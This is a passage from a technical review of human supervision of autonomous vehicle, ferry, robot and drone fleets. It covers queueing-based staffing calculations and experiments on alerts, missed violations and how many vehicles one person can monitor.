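The theorem also requires cars to arrive more slowly than a single supervisor could deal with them. This would keep the load below one, where a large team has little to do. The formula holds without this condition, because a system that turns away whatever it can't handle never builds up an endless queue. The group itself seems to ignore the condition, since *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) applies the formula to traffic that keeps several supervisors busy on average.

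Suppose a company runs sixty ferries, each of which needs three minutes of help every half hour, and employs twelve supervisors. The total load is 6. If the company forms three separate teams of four, with twenty ferries each, every team has a load of 2 and leaves

(2⁴/4!) / (1 + 2 + 2 + 1.33 + 0.67) = 0.67 / 7 = 9.5%

of requests unserved. One team of twelve with the full load of 6 leaves 1.1%. The staff and the work are the same, but a small team turns a ferry away when its four members are busy, even if people in the next room are idle. Dedicated assignment does worse still. A supervisor with five ferries has a load of 0.5 and misses about a third of their requests (slightly fewer in practice, because a ferry already getting help doesn't send another request). To match the pooled team, the three small teams would need about six people each, or eighteen in all.

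A pooled supervisor needs time to get oriented to an unfamiliar vehicle. Cummings and Mitchell call this time cognitive reorientation, and they could not separate it from the rest of the interaction. The delay would have to be large to make pooling worse than using small teams. If every request took the pooled team 50% longer, its load would rise to 9 and it would leave 8.3% of requests unserved, still slightly fewer than the small teams.

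Some requests can wait, as Monday's did. A related formula, Erlang C, applies to these, and call centres use it for callers who stay on the line. With the same numbers, 14% of requests to the small teams would wait more than 20 seconds, compared with 1.2% of requests to the pooled team. A wait that long would have left Monday's supervisor almost no time to act.

### Requests that arrive together

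All of these results depend on how often vehicles need help, and published rates differ widely. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, cites an estimate that 19,072 supervisors working in shifts could support all driving in the United States. The estimate assumes each vehicle needs five minutes of help every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged their automation in California in 2018. Hickert, Yan and Wu cite a 2023 press report of one remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles for Cruise's cars in San Francisco. At 15 miles an hour, that is one every 10 to 20 minutes, over a thousand times the Waymo rate. The two rates count different events, but a staffing plan based on one would not work if the other were right.

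The more dangerous assumption is that vehicles need help independently of one another. Pooling supervisors works because one harbour is usually quiet while another is busy, and that advantage disappears when a shared cause makes them all busy at once. Goodall considers an emergency in which the authorities close a city's roads and every self-driving car there needs a person at the same time. Boston alone would have 147,000 vehicles on the road, far more than the 19,072 supervisors for the whole country, of whom only some would be on shift. A storm or a faulty map update could cause the same problem for a fleet on a smaller scale.

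### Violations that produce no request

The loss formula counts only the cases that reach the team. Suppose the ferries have the runtime monitor from the earlier example, which misses 5% of violations, and nobody notices those by chance. With three small teams, 14% of violations get no response because the monitor missed them or everyone was busy. Pooling the teams reduces this to 6.1%, and unlimited staff would reduce it only to 5%. Once a centre has pooled its supervisors, most of the violations that get no response are ones the monitor missed, and a reliability figure based on answered requests leaves them out.

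On average, six of the twelve supervisors in a pooled team are free. If they divided the sixty ferries between them, each would have ten to watch, and by the scanning formula, at six seconds per screen, a violation would wait an average of 24 seconds for a look. But no supervisor in the pool is assigned to watch any particular ferry, and the division would have to change whenever someone took a request. Wolf and colleagues' framework has a similar gap. A fleet manager who takes over a vehicle becomes a remote operator, so the fleet goes unwatched unless someone else takes on that job.

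The company could reserve three of its twelve supervisors for watching. With only nine handling requests, 7.5% of requests would go unserved. Each watcher would cover twenty ferries, with an average wait of 54 seconds, which is longer than Tuesday's time budget. Spreading attention evenly over a large fleet is therefore a poor way to catch fast violations.

### Sending a supervisor because of the situation

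A centre could instead send supervisors to vehicles because of where they are or what is around them, so a vehicle wouldn't have to request help or recognise that it is in difficulty. Hickert and colleagues model supervision this way. In their basic version, a supervisor takes over when both the merging car and some vehicle on the highway could reach the merge point within a set time if they accelerated fully. If the set time is five seconds, a vehicle travelling at 25 metres per second that can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared could reach the merge point from up to 150 metres away.

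Hickert, Yan and Wu tested the idea on traffic from three Californian counties. They used road-sensor counts from Wednesday 1 August 2018 to reconstruct a day's interstate traffic in a simulator, with 1,097 merge points and a five-second horizon. They made 25%, 50% or 75% of the vehicles autonomous and counted how many supervisors would have been busy at the peak. In some runs the autonomous cars cooperated by sharing their planned paths and changing lanes to make room. Two comparisons had supervisors watch every merge, or every autonomous car for its whole time on the interstate. The peaks with half the vehicles autonomous were:

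| County | Merge points | Possible conflicts only | Possible conflicts, cooperating cars | Every merge | Every car throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 192 | 45 | 30 | 75 | 6,785 |
| San Bernardino | 289 | 35 | 33 | 77 | 6,813 |
| Los Angeles | 616 | 48 | 36 | 60 | 10,181 |

Cooperation lowered average speeds by about 3% at most. Pooling supervisors across the three counties reduced the number needed, and the saving grew as the required reliability rose. (For the pooling calculation, the paper defines μ as the average time per task where the formula needs its inverse. This may be only a slip in the notation, and the peaks in the table come straight from the simulation.)

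The paper's main result is a reduction of more than 99% compared with one supervisor per car. That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because a person who watches a car throughout could catch any visible failure, while these teams see only merges. The study assumes that the cars can keep to their lanes unaided, so a car that drifted out of its lane without warning on an empty stretch of road would not bring in a supervisor. The supervisor count also leaves out breaks and pauses between tasks.

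The five-second horizon is also short. Hickert, Yan and Wu support it with a review in which over 80% of average takeover times were below five seconds, and with Cruise's report that staff answered 98% of remote sessions within three seconds. But answering a session doesn't include understanding the scene, which took about 29 seconds at best in the off-road trials. Vehicles seldom accelerate as hard as they can, so supervisors would usually have more than five seconds, but a longer horizon would include more cars and require more staff.

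When cars may break their limits without warning, watching every merge seems better than watching only possible conflicts between cars that did not cooperate. Watching every merge needed 1.2 to 2.3 times as many supervisors across the three counties and three shares of autonomous cars, but it requires only a map and the car's position. Watching only conflicts also requires the position and speed of the surrounding traffic. The simulator provides these exactly, but a real car may measure them wrongly.

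A ferry company could apply the same idea by having someone watch each ferry as it passes the breakwater. If that takes 2 minutes of a 20-minute crossing, five ferries would occupy one supervisor half the time, and the timetable could keep the passages from overlapping. The supervisor would then be watching if Tuesday's ferry drifted there. They would still miss the regatta closure, because nobody would have listed it as a place to watch. After hundreds of uneventful passages, they might miss the drift even while watching, as people do when targets are rare.

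Software could choose which vehicles to look at without a fixed list. In *FleetAgent*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that reads a short message from each car, containing the nearby map, the objects the car has detected and its planned path. The model describes the scene for the supervisor and rates the urgency of intervening from 0 to 10, even if the car has sent no request. The team created dangerous examples by replacing the human driver's path in recorded drives with an unsuitable one. Such a system might well catch a car that plans to cross a boundary on its own map, but it is much less likely to catch one that has failed to detect a barrier, because the barrier will also be missing from the message.

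## Experiments that removed alerts from remote supervisors

Formulas can predict how long a violation will go unnoticed without an alert, but they depend on guesses about how people monitor and decide. Researchers can replace some of those guesses with measurements by having people supervise the same vehicles with and without alerts. Few have done this for remote supervision, and the results of the two most relevant experiments appear to conflict. People took longer to intervene without warnings in one experiment, but in the other they intervened more often when an alert they had come to expect did not appear.

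### Robots that drift off their paths

Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024), in *Show Me What's Wrong*, had 22 people, mostly students aged 19 to 28, watch simulated robots move back and forth across a map, as a farm robot covers a field. Every five seconds, the software picked a robot at random and turned it 15 degrees off its path. The participant could correct it by selecting it in a list beside the map and then clicking on its path. If the participant didn't do this within six seconds, the robot either returned to its path on its own or stopped until the participant restarted it. Each robot earned ten points a second while on its path, five while off it and none while stopped.

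Each person did four sessions of two and a half minutes, with three or six robots and with or without warnings. A warning was an orange icon that appeared in the list beside any robot that had left its path. Without warnings, only the map showed the deviation. A red icon marked stopped robots in every session. Before each session, the team told participants whether to expect warnings. One person preferred to watch and never corrected a robot, so the analysis covers 21 people. These were the average differences between sessions without warnings and sessions with them:

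| Change without warnings | Three robots | Six robots |
|---|---|---|
| Time to correct a drifting robot | 1.0 s longer | 2.1 s longer |
| Full stops per session | 0.5 more (not significant) | 1.5 more |
| Total time off the path | 8.7 s more (not significant) | 19.7 s more |
| Points earned | 61 fewer (not significant) | 172 fewer |

A two-second delay used up a third of the six seconds these participants had, but would hardly matter to the ferry supervisor, who has 50. With six robots and no warnings, participants failed to correct roughly a quarter of the deviations in time. In a typical session, about 18% of deviations ended with the robot returning by itself, and two of the 30 or so ended in a full stop. With warnings, both figures were typically zero. The average correction time seems to leave out uncorrected deviations, so the true delay was probably more than two seconds. Participants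 restarted stopped robots about equally fast in all four kinds of session, as one would expect, since the red icon appeared in all of them.

Doubling the number of robots from three to six added 1.2 seconds to participants' correction time when they had no warnings, but barely changed it when they did. If participants looked at each robot for about three-quarters of a second, the scanning formula predicts an average wait of 0.5 seconds with three robots and 1.6 seconds with six, which leaves about half a second in both cases for the deviation to become visible. Two measurements can't test a formula that has been fitted to them, but the fit suggests why the two-second delay won't apply in a control room. Participants saw all six robots on one small map, whereas a supervisor who spends six seconds on each of six camera views would have an average wait of 12.5 seconds.

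Warnings also changed where people looked. More than half the participants said that when they had warnings, they watched the list for trouble and used the map mainly to steer robots back. Bahodi and colleagues worry that such people lose their overview of the situation. This worry is reasonable, but the warnings in the experiment never missed a deviation, so the experiment did not show what happens when someone is watching the list and an icon fails to appear. The sessions without warnings resembled a control centre whose staff know they have no runtime monitor, whereas Tuesday's supervisor had a monitor and no reason to think it had missed anything.

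### What alarms do for the rest of the job

Supervisors usually have other work besides catching faults. In *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams*, Chien, Wang and colleagues (2011) gave people six simulated robots to search an office building for disaster victims. The participants looked for victims in small camera pictures, marked them on a map and freed robots that got stuck. In one 15-minute session, a panel showed every robot's status. In another, it showed one alarm at a time, in order of arrival. In a third, there was no panel, so participants had to spot stuck robots on the map or in the camera pictures.

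*Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms*, by Lewis, Chien and colleagues, reports an experiment with 30 people. Faults went undetected for a total of 1,210 seconds without alarms and 933 seconds with the full panel of alarms, a reduction of 23%. The total was 1,120 seconds when alarms appeared one at a time, so most of the benefit disappeared when participants could not choose which robot to help first. People with the full panel also turned sooner to robots that had a victim in view, and the total delay fell from 1,559 to 1,303 seconds. No alarm covered victims, so the alarms apparently freed attention for other tasks.

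The alarms did not improve the search itself, since participants found about as many victims and covered about as much ground in all three sessions. It is also unclear whether the alarms helped or hurt situation awareness. Lewis and colleagues first reported that people with the full panel took longer to mark a victim after selecting the robot (17.6 seconds against 14.9). *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, a reanalysis of the same experiment, says in its summary of results that they took less time.

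In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise a real four-legged Boston Dynamics robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking pictures of objects it had detected. Each person did one ten-minute session without alerts, one with alerts based on fixed rules and one with alerts from a trained model. The fixed rules raised an alert if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored no new ground in 10 seconds. The team trained the model on 134 simulated missions to request help when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to be useful.

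The robot explored 569 square metres on average without alerts, 596 with the fixed rules and 678 with the model. The model also raised fewer alerts than the fixed rules, about 11 per session against 17, and 63% of its alerts led to a useful intervention, compared with 47%. Participants rated their workload at 52 out of 100 without alerts, 44 with the fixed rules and 39 with the model. Several said that alerts were most useful while they were busy checking objects. Simple alerts therefore seem to have made the work easier but added little to the area explored, while better-timed alerts made the work easier and helped the robot explore more.

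The training would be a poor guide to mission limits, though, because it rewarded the model for exploring new ground, and a robot that wanders into a forbidden tunnel is doing that. Such a model would be unlikely to raise an alert. It might also fail to report a violation because it predicted that the supervisor's help would achieve nothing. Withholding an alert for that reason is sensible when a robot is stuck, but a supervisor needs to know about a broken limit even if the only remedy is to call someone else.

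### An alert that failed to appear

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) removed an alert without telling the 24 people in their experiment. The participants monitored videos of automated cars driving around a simulation of Coventry, in four 15-minute trials with 3, 5, 7 and 9 cars. They had to identify stuck cars and assign them to another, imaginary remote operator. For each car, the screen showed the view ahead, a timer that ran while the car was stationary, a text message giving the reason for the stop and a coloured border. The border normally turned from green to amber after the car had been stationary for ten seconds. A red border meant that the car could not determine whether it would be able to move again.

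In each trial, one car's last event was a long stop during which the border did not change, so each participant had four missing alerts. Two of these stops were designed to need an intervention, such as when a car stayed put after the light turned green. The other two were equally long but needed no intervention.

Without the amber border, people intervened more often, whether or not the car needed help. Bogg and Birrell had expected them to overlook more stuck cars. The increase was significant both for stops that needed help (*Z* = −2.858, *p* = .004) and for those that did not (*Z* = −3.166, *p* = .002) in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each person's results in two conditions. In signal detection terms, hits and false alarms rose together, as they do when people lower their threshold for acting. There is no sign that participants got better at distinguishing a stuck car from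 a waiting one.

Participants also relied heavily on the cars' text messages. They intervened 92% of the time when a message requested help and left the car alone 94% of the time when it did not. The second figure combines cars that needed no help with stuck cars whose messages did not request it. These stuck cars matter most for silent violations, but participants could miss many of them and still reach 94%, because ordinary stops far outnumbered stuck cars.

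### Why the two results differ

The alerts in the two experiments meant different things. Bahodi and colleagues' orange icon meant that a robot had gone wrong, so removing it took away a reason to act. Bogg and Birrell designed the amber border to draw attention to a car that might be stuck, but told participants it meant that the car had stopped and expected the stop to be temporary. Removing the change to amber therefore took away a reason to wait. They also told participants that green meant the car was moving, so a participant who saw a green border, a still picture and a running timer could reasonably conclude that the car had not detected that it had stopped.

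The effect of removing an alert also depends on what information remains on the screen. Without the orange icon, the only evidence of a deviation was a small change of direction on the map, which lasted six seconds before the robot stopped or corrected itself. Without the amber border, participants still had the timer, the message and the picture, and the stops that needed help lasted 51 seconds on average. Finding the stationary car was easy, and the hard part was deciding whether to intervene. Removing an alert would naturally slow people's responses when they have to search for the problem, and change their willingness to act when the problem is in plain view.

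Participants' expectations also differed. Bahodi and colleagues' participants knew when there would be no warnings, so they could infer nothing from a missing icon. In the Coventry experiment, about 68% of events were designed to trigger a colour change, and nobody had warned participants that the change might not appear. They could therefore take its absence as a sign that no event was occurring.

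Intervening had few drawbacks in either experiment. Correcting a robot took a few clicks and drew attention away from the others, but it earned points. Supervisors handed cars over to a fictional operator, so they took up no colleague's time. In a real control centre, a needless intervention does take up a colleague's time and can leave another vehicle's request unanswered. Supervisors who knew this might hesitate longer before intervening when the border is green.

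The order of events could explain part of Bogg and Birrell's result. The stop without an alert always came at the end of a trial, while most of the stops they compared it with came earlier. By then participants had seen many stops and may have become less patient, or quicker to recognise a stuck car. After the first trial or two, they may also have noticed that the last stop was often unusual. Omitting the alert at random points in the trial would have separated these effects from the effect of the border.

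Tuesday's ferry combines the harder part of each experiment, because the evidence on the screen is as slight as a robot's change of direction and the supervisor expects an alert, as Bogg and Birrell's participants did. But a missing alert can make a supervisor suspicious only if they have already noticed the event that should have triggered it. Bogg and Birrell's participants could see that the car had stopped, while the ferry supervisor sees water and the far shore and has no reason to wonder why there is no alert.

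Bogg and Birrell recommend that a car send confirming messages while all is well and stop when it is unsure, so that silence prompts the supervisor to look. This has an advantage over ordinary alarms, because a dead data link would also stop the confirmations. It would not help with the regatta closure that nobody entered in the route file, or with a position estimate that is 20 metres off, because the software would go on confirming that all was well.

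### The urge to intervene

Bogg and Birrell also found that the longer a car stood still, the more likely people were to intervene (*r* = .828, *p* < .001). More than half of all needless interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average, compared with only 6% while pedestrians were in the road, which took 12 seconds. One participant explained that as time passed without further information, it became harder to believe that a stop was deliberate.

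Bogg and Birrell attribute this to the Zeigarnik effect, in which an unfinished task keeps drawing a person's attention, and to action bias, a preference for acting over waiting. On their account, the amber border reassures people that the car is aware of its situation, so they feel less pressure to act.

Stops that needed help lasted 51 seconds on average in this experiment, compared with about 20 seconds for all stops, so a long stop was more likely to mean trouble. Someone who weighed the evidence would therefore have intervened more as the timer ran on, even without any such pressure. The needless interventions during passenger stops show that participants lacked the information to tell these stops from ones that needed help. Several suggested remedies such as a camera inside the car or messages about the passengers' progress.

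The readiness to intervene also appears in other experiments. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), Bogg and Birrell's main report on the same trials, people with only three cars tended to micro-manage them. About 81% of Bahodi and colleagues' participants said they tried to correct drifting robots rather than wait to see whether the robots would return by themselves. Some explained that they could not predict when a robot would recover.

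More experienced people seem to wait longer before intervening. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated robot, without alerts, as it explored four sets of tunnels. The researchers planned a point in each mission at which the robot would fail. Each person could intervene once per mission by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to, which ended the mission. The team later simulated what the robot would have done next. The 11 novices intervened earlier than the 11 people with some experience of robotics and the 5 experts, who waited until closer to the planned failure and gave the robot time to free itself.

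Novices intervened quickly, but the robot explored no significantly larger area after their interventions than when left alone. It explored more after interventions by the other two groups. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices gave themselves 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experts' 6.8 and well above the middle group's 4.2. The differences in timing and area are less certain than the published statistics suggest, because the analysis treats each person's four missions as if different people had done them, and there were only five experts.

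In the mission that came closest to a silent violation, the robot kept moving but turned into a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter new one. In the other three, it visibly got stuck against an obstacle or in a dead end. Only a few participants noticed and corrected the wrong turn, and the robot explored more on its own than it did after people intervened. People thus appear to intervene when they see signs of trouble, especially a stopped vehicle, and to be less likely to catch a vehicle that keeps moving normally in the wrong place.

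Most participants said they would rather have the robot ask for help than decide themselves when to intervene, and all but two said they would help if asked. The written answers suggested that novices felt this most strongly, but the team found no significant effect of experience on the preference. Professionals also seem willing to hold back from intervening. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), which covers 16 real search missions, operators were often content to leave robots alone while the robots performed well, though they differed in how much control they preferred.

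### People who wait for the sound

In *Auditory Decision Aiding in Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Donmez, Cummings and Graham had 39 US military personnel supervise one simulated drone and then four, or four and then one, while attacking targets and listening to radio traffic. Winds blew drones off course four times in each scenario. About half the participants heard a single eight-millisecond beep once a drone had completely left its course. The others heard a continuous sound like wind, which grew stronger as the drone drifted, and they responded 1.9 seconds (19%) sooner on average. Some of this gain probably comes from hearing the warning earlier, because the continuous sound began to change before a drone had fully left its course.

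The experiment had no condition without sound, because real drone stations already add beeps to what the screen shows and the team took that as its baseline. The results therefore can't show how much an alert helps compared with none, but they show how people came to depend on one. Graham and Cummings (2007) write in *Assessing the Impact of Auditory Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators*, a technical report on the same experiment, that most participants relied on the sound and did not look for deviations until they heard it. They also suspect that some people who had already seen a drone drifting waited for the beep to confirm it.

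Such people would be poorly placed to notice a deviation if the beep failed to sound or they didn't hear it. Participants missed only 9 of the 312 deviations, but six of those misses were by the ten people who had a beep for deviations and a continuous sound for a separate task, dealing with late arrivals at targets. This group missed 7.5% of its deviations, compared with 1.3% for everyone else. The numbers are small and the difference was not statistically significant, but it is what one would expect if the continuous sound drowned out the beep. Similarly, people who had the wind sound for deviations were slowest to deal with late arrivals when a beep announced them. Two-thirds of those who had a beep for either task found it hard to distinguish from background noise.

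A longer or repeated beep would help with that. Several participants found a constant sound tiring, and some pilots did not want to listen to noise for hours every day.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested touch instead, using a vest that vibrated to show where danger was. Eighteen people monitored a simulated car or drone as up to three others closed in on it. They rated their situation awareness higher with the vest than with camera views alone, even when the screens were off. A person who can't see anything may feel well informed because the vest vibrates only for what matters. These ratings are weak evidence about whether a vest would make a supervisor act in time, because nobody had to intervene.

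### Frequent faults and short sessions

Bahodi and colleagues' design isolates the effect of an alert well. The same people worked with and without warnings, in a balanced order, and the robots went wrong at the same rate, so the warnings are the most likely cause of the difference. The experiment is a weaker guide to how large the difference would be in a control room, where violations may be much rarer. In the experiment, a robot left its path every five seconds, or 720 times an hour. At the rate in the earlier worked example, one violation per 100 vehicle-hours, a supervisor with six vehicles would meet one about every 17 hours, which is 12,000 times less often. Even Bogg and Birrell's cars needed help about once every ten minutes each, which is 600 times the rate in the example.

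Sessions of two and a half minutes with constant faults can't show how supervisors perform when faults are rare or watches are long. Even the 15-minute trials are short compared with a shift, so the experiments probably understate how long a subtle violation would go unnoticed during a quiet one.

Using students could bias the results either way. Professionals would know the vehicles and where trouble is likely, so they might notice a drift sooner. But they might also give the vehicle more time to recover, as the experts did in the tunnels, or have learned from months of reliable alarms that they don't need to look. Participants also risked only points or an imaginary fleet, so they had less reason to be careful than someone responsible for passengers, and less reason to worry about stopping a vehicle needlessly.

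No laboratory can reproduce the real rate of missed violations, which in the worked example was about one per 400 hours of a supervisor's work. A practical substitute is to give people a long run of reliable alerts and then withhold one without notice, during a violation that is hard to see. Bogg and Birrell came closest, but their stationary cars were easy to see. Each person also met four missing alerts in about an hour of monitoring, so only the first could have been a complete surprise. Comparing responses to the first and the fourth would show whether people had begun to expect the alert to fail, but Bogg and Birrell group the missing alerts only by whether the car needed help.

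## Experiments that changed the number of vehicles, the time available or the team

A control centre chooses how many vehicles each supervisor has and whether supervisors share them, although it can't choose when its runtime monitor will miss a violation. Its routes also determine much of the time supervisors have to respond, since a drifting ferry takes longer to hit anything if its corridor is further from the breakwater. Researchers have varied all of these, mostly with one supervisor at a time.

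### Ferries and ships

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) had 32 people supervise simulated autonomous ferries from a control centre ashore. Each person dealt with two critical events. In the first, the ferry detected the event and handed over control. In the second, the person had to detect the event and take over. The team also varied the participants' background (navigators or video game players), how long they had watched beforehand (5 or 30 minutes), the number of vessels (one or three), the time available to act (20 or 60 seconds), and whether they had a decision support system.

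People performed worse when they supervised three vessels, when they had only 20 seconds available, and when they had no decision support. The longer watch affected their boredom but had only minor effects on their performance. Neither navigators nor gamers outperformed the other.

The last two results are weak evidence that experience and long watches don't matter. The experiment had 32 participants and five conditions with two levels each, which make 32 combinations, so each combination probably went to one person and each comparison was between two groups of 16. A comparison that small has about a one in four chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The experiment also stopped after thirty minutes, which is roughly when the performance of Mackworth's watchers began to decline clearly.

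The effect of the time limit is easier to believe. A supervisor who scans three screens in rotation, at 6 seconds each, waits 4 seconds on average, and up to 12, before looking at the right one. A 12-second wait uses up only a fifth of a 60-second window but more than half of a 20-second one. The remote operators of off-road vehicles who took 29 seconds to understand a reported problem would have missed the 20-second window even with a single vessel.

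The announced event always came first, so comparing the two events would mix the effect of the missing announcement with the effects of practice and of knowing that things could go wrong. Researchers could still use the data to test whether extra vessels do more harm when nobody announces the danger, because the number of vessels varied in both events. Veitch (2023) has publicly released the raw data, which include what is needed to measure reaction times.

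*Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019), a master's thesis, tested larger fleets with almost no alerts. Thirteen men with maritime experience supervised one, three or six simulated cargo ships in four half-hour sessions. The control station had no audible alarms or pop-up messages because Arholm did not want people to rely on them. One display could change colour to indicate a general error, but the participant had to find out what was wrong. The first session was uneventful, to build trust in the automation. Each of the others contained an incident, such as a rudder failure or a vessel that suddenly appeared on the chart.

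Participants took an average of 37 seconds to react with one ship, 25 with three and 52 with six. These differences were not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance, as each average came from four people. People with six ships reported significantly lower situation awareness and a higher workload than people with one. Those who felt more aware also thought they had performed better, but they did not keep significantly further from the other vessel. How aware supervisors feel may therefore be a poor guide to how many ships they can handle.

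MUNIN, a European project on unmanned ships, had suggested the same number, six ships per supervisor. The supervisor would actively monitor each ship for five minutes, then passively monitor all six for half an hour. Arholm found no explanation of how the project had arrived at this plan or tested it. If the supervisor looked at only one ship at a time during the active phase, a violation on a ship they had just checked could go unnoticed for 25 minutes.

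The thesis also cites a 2018 maritime experiment with 12 people. All but one of those without special training missed an automation failure that triggered no alarm.

### How Coventry arrived at five cars

Published estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from 2 to 12. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* attributes much of this spread to experiments that mixed monitoring with helping vehicles. Bogg and Birrell therefore studied monitoring alone. Participants in the Coventry trials watched 3, 5, 7 or 9 cars on a single 50-inch screen and passed stuck cars to an imaginary colleague, so they spent no time on rescues. The researchers measured participants' performance, workload, situation awareness and decisions.

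Situation awareness was highest with five cars and monitoring was best with five to seven, so only five was best on both measures. The team tested only odd numbers of cars, so the results don't show whether four or six would work as well as five, or better.

Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) used this to advise that one person can safely monitor up to five. It gives an average response time of 13 seconds and says that performance "dropped considerably" with nine cars, whereas the paper's abstract says that people could manage temporary surges to nine without a significant loss. Both could be true if average performance fell but varied too much between people for the drop to be statistically significant. The nine-car trial lasted only 15 minutes, so a control centre should still be cautious about relying on such surges.

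The advice applies to cars that report their status in detail, as Coventry's did with borders, timers and messages. Every car that needed help was also stationary. A car that kept driving on a closed road would have shown none of these signs, and the experiment does not show whether anyone could spot it among five cars.

### Four drones, with and without an assistant

The clearest comparison of silent and signalled problems comes from NASA's Ames Research Center. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues asked ten certified drone pilots to supervise four simulated drones that were mapping a wildfire. Each pilot flew four trials of about 15 minutes. In two trials, one drone's battery began to drain unusually fast, and in the other two, a weather inversion reduced visibility for all four drones. Pilots could choose from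 a short menu of actions, such as sending drones back to base or landing them at once.

In half the trials, pilots had a software assistant that displayed a risk score from 0 to 100, sent a chat message whenever the score changed and recommended an action once the score reached 50. Without it, the screens still showed the battery and weather information, but the pilots had to notice the change themselves.

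| | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who acted on the battery fault | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pilots who acted on the bad weather | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average time to first action, battery fault | 78 s | 43 s |
| Average time to first action, bad weather | 67 s | 34 s |

The battery fault was a silent failure, while the weather was closer to a silent violation, because visibility fell below the legal minimum for visual flight. Half the pilots did nothing about the weather. The average times without the assistant understate the delay, because they leave out the pilots who never acted.

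The paper's abstract reports no significant difference in objective performance between the two conditions, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. Eight pilots acted on the battery fault only with the assistant, and none acted on it only without the assistant. If the assistant made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a hundred experiments. Half the pilots flew the assisted trials first, so they had already encountered both problems when they flew without it.

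Pilots rated their situation awareness almost identically without the assistant (27.4 out of 46) and with it (27.3). Pilots who had not noticed a fault had little reason to feel unaware of it. The ratings fit Arholm's finding that people's feeling of awareness did not track their performance.

The assistant raised an alert, recommended a remedy and preselected it in the menu. Nine pilots followed its recommendations in both assisted trials, and the tenth acted before a recommendation arrived. The study therefore can't show how much of the benefit would remain with a plain alarm. The assistant's messages also followed a script that matched the events, so the study didn't test what these pilots would do if the assistant failed to report a draining battery.

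### Larger drone fleets

NASA's Langley Research Center has also looked for a limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise. Aerospace America describes a study in which Langley flew five drones at once, each with its own supervisor, and then ran simulations in which one person supervised several aircraft. The researchers also showed operators still pictures of a display for ten vehicles. The amount of information worried the operators, and the researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new interface.

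The ten-vehicle result is based on opinions about pictures, so a consultant who heard the results presented read too much into them by concluding that more than four aircraft would be problematic. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the number depends on what the supervisor has to do.

In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots wore mixed-reality headsets and supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting five buildings. The headset showed a status board and a miniature of the site with the drones moving through it, and gave visual and audible warnings of problems such as a lost GPS signal. Pilots could reroute a drone or fly it by hand. Each mission lasted seven minutes, and the researchers paused it three times, hid the display and asked the pilots questions about what was going on.

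| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

As the fleet grew, pilots kept a fairly good picture of the inspection but lost track of which drones were in trouble. Most of that loss came between five and ten drones. Output per drone dropped later, but that may only be because the drones had few points left to inspect, as fifteen drones covered about 480 of the 532.

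Xu and colleagues consider 5 to 10 drones a practical range. One pilot said of the largest fleet, "15 I only do in a simulator." The fan-out estimate was 10.6, which the researchers treat as an upper limit because the simulated drones were so reliable.

With 5 drones, pilots rearranged routes to finish buildings sooner, while with 15 they mostly left the drones alone until a warning appeared. This was sensible, and it worked because the warnings came. But a larger fleet makes supervisors more dependent on alerts, and so more likely to miss a violation that triggers none. During a GPS failure, for example, the miniature showed the drone in slightly the wrong place, and pilots used the camera for precise flying. A warning had told them that the position was unreliable. If a monitor uses a wrong position without detecting the error, the supervisor gets no such warning.

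A supervisor's fleet may also grow or shrink during a shift, for example when they have to take over the vehicles of a colleague who is called away. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments on this, with 34 people in all. Participants watched seven-second clips of drones flying across a map. The number of drones changed from clip to clip, ranging from 4 to 24. One drone vanished partway through each clip without any alert, and participants had to report which of four colours it had been.

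Changing the number of drones by two had little effect on accuracy, but people found a given number more tiring to watch just after watching a slightly larger group, and less tiring just after a slightly smaller one. With changes of eight or more, this pattern disappeared, but accuracy was affected. People who had just moved to a larger group were less accurate than people who had already been watching that many drones, and people who had just moved to a smaller group were more accurate.

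Hunt and colleagues read these patterns from graphs rather than from statistical tests, and watching a seven-second clip is very different from working a shift. If the pattern held in a control room, it would be a reason to share an absent colleague's ferries among several people. A supervisor who went from five ferries to seven would probably cope better than one who suddenly had ten.

### Why the recommended numbers differ

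These studies seem to disagree about how many vehicles a person can supervise, but they gave people different jobs:

| Study | Vehicles per person | Supervisor's job | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arholm | 1, 3 or 6 ships | Watch, and take control if necessary | A change of colour for a general error |
| *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* | 3, 5, 7 and 9 cars | Watch, and pass on stuck cars | Coloured borders and text messages |
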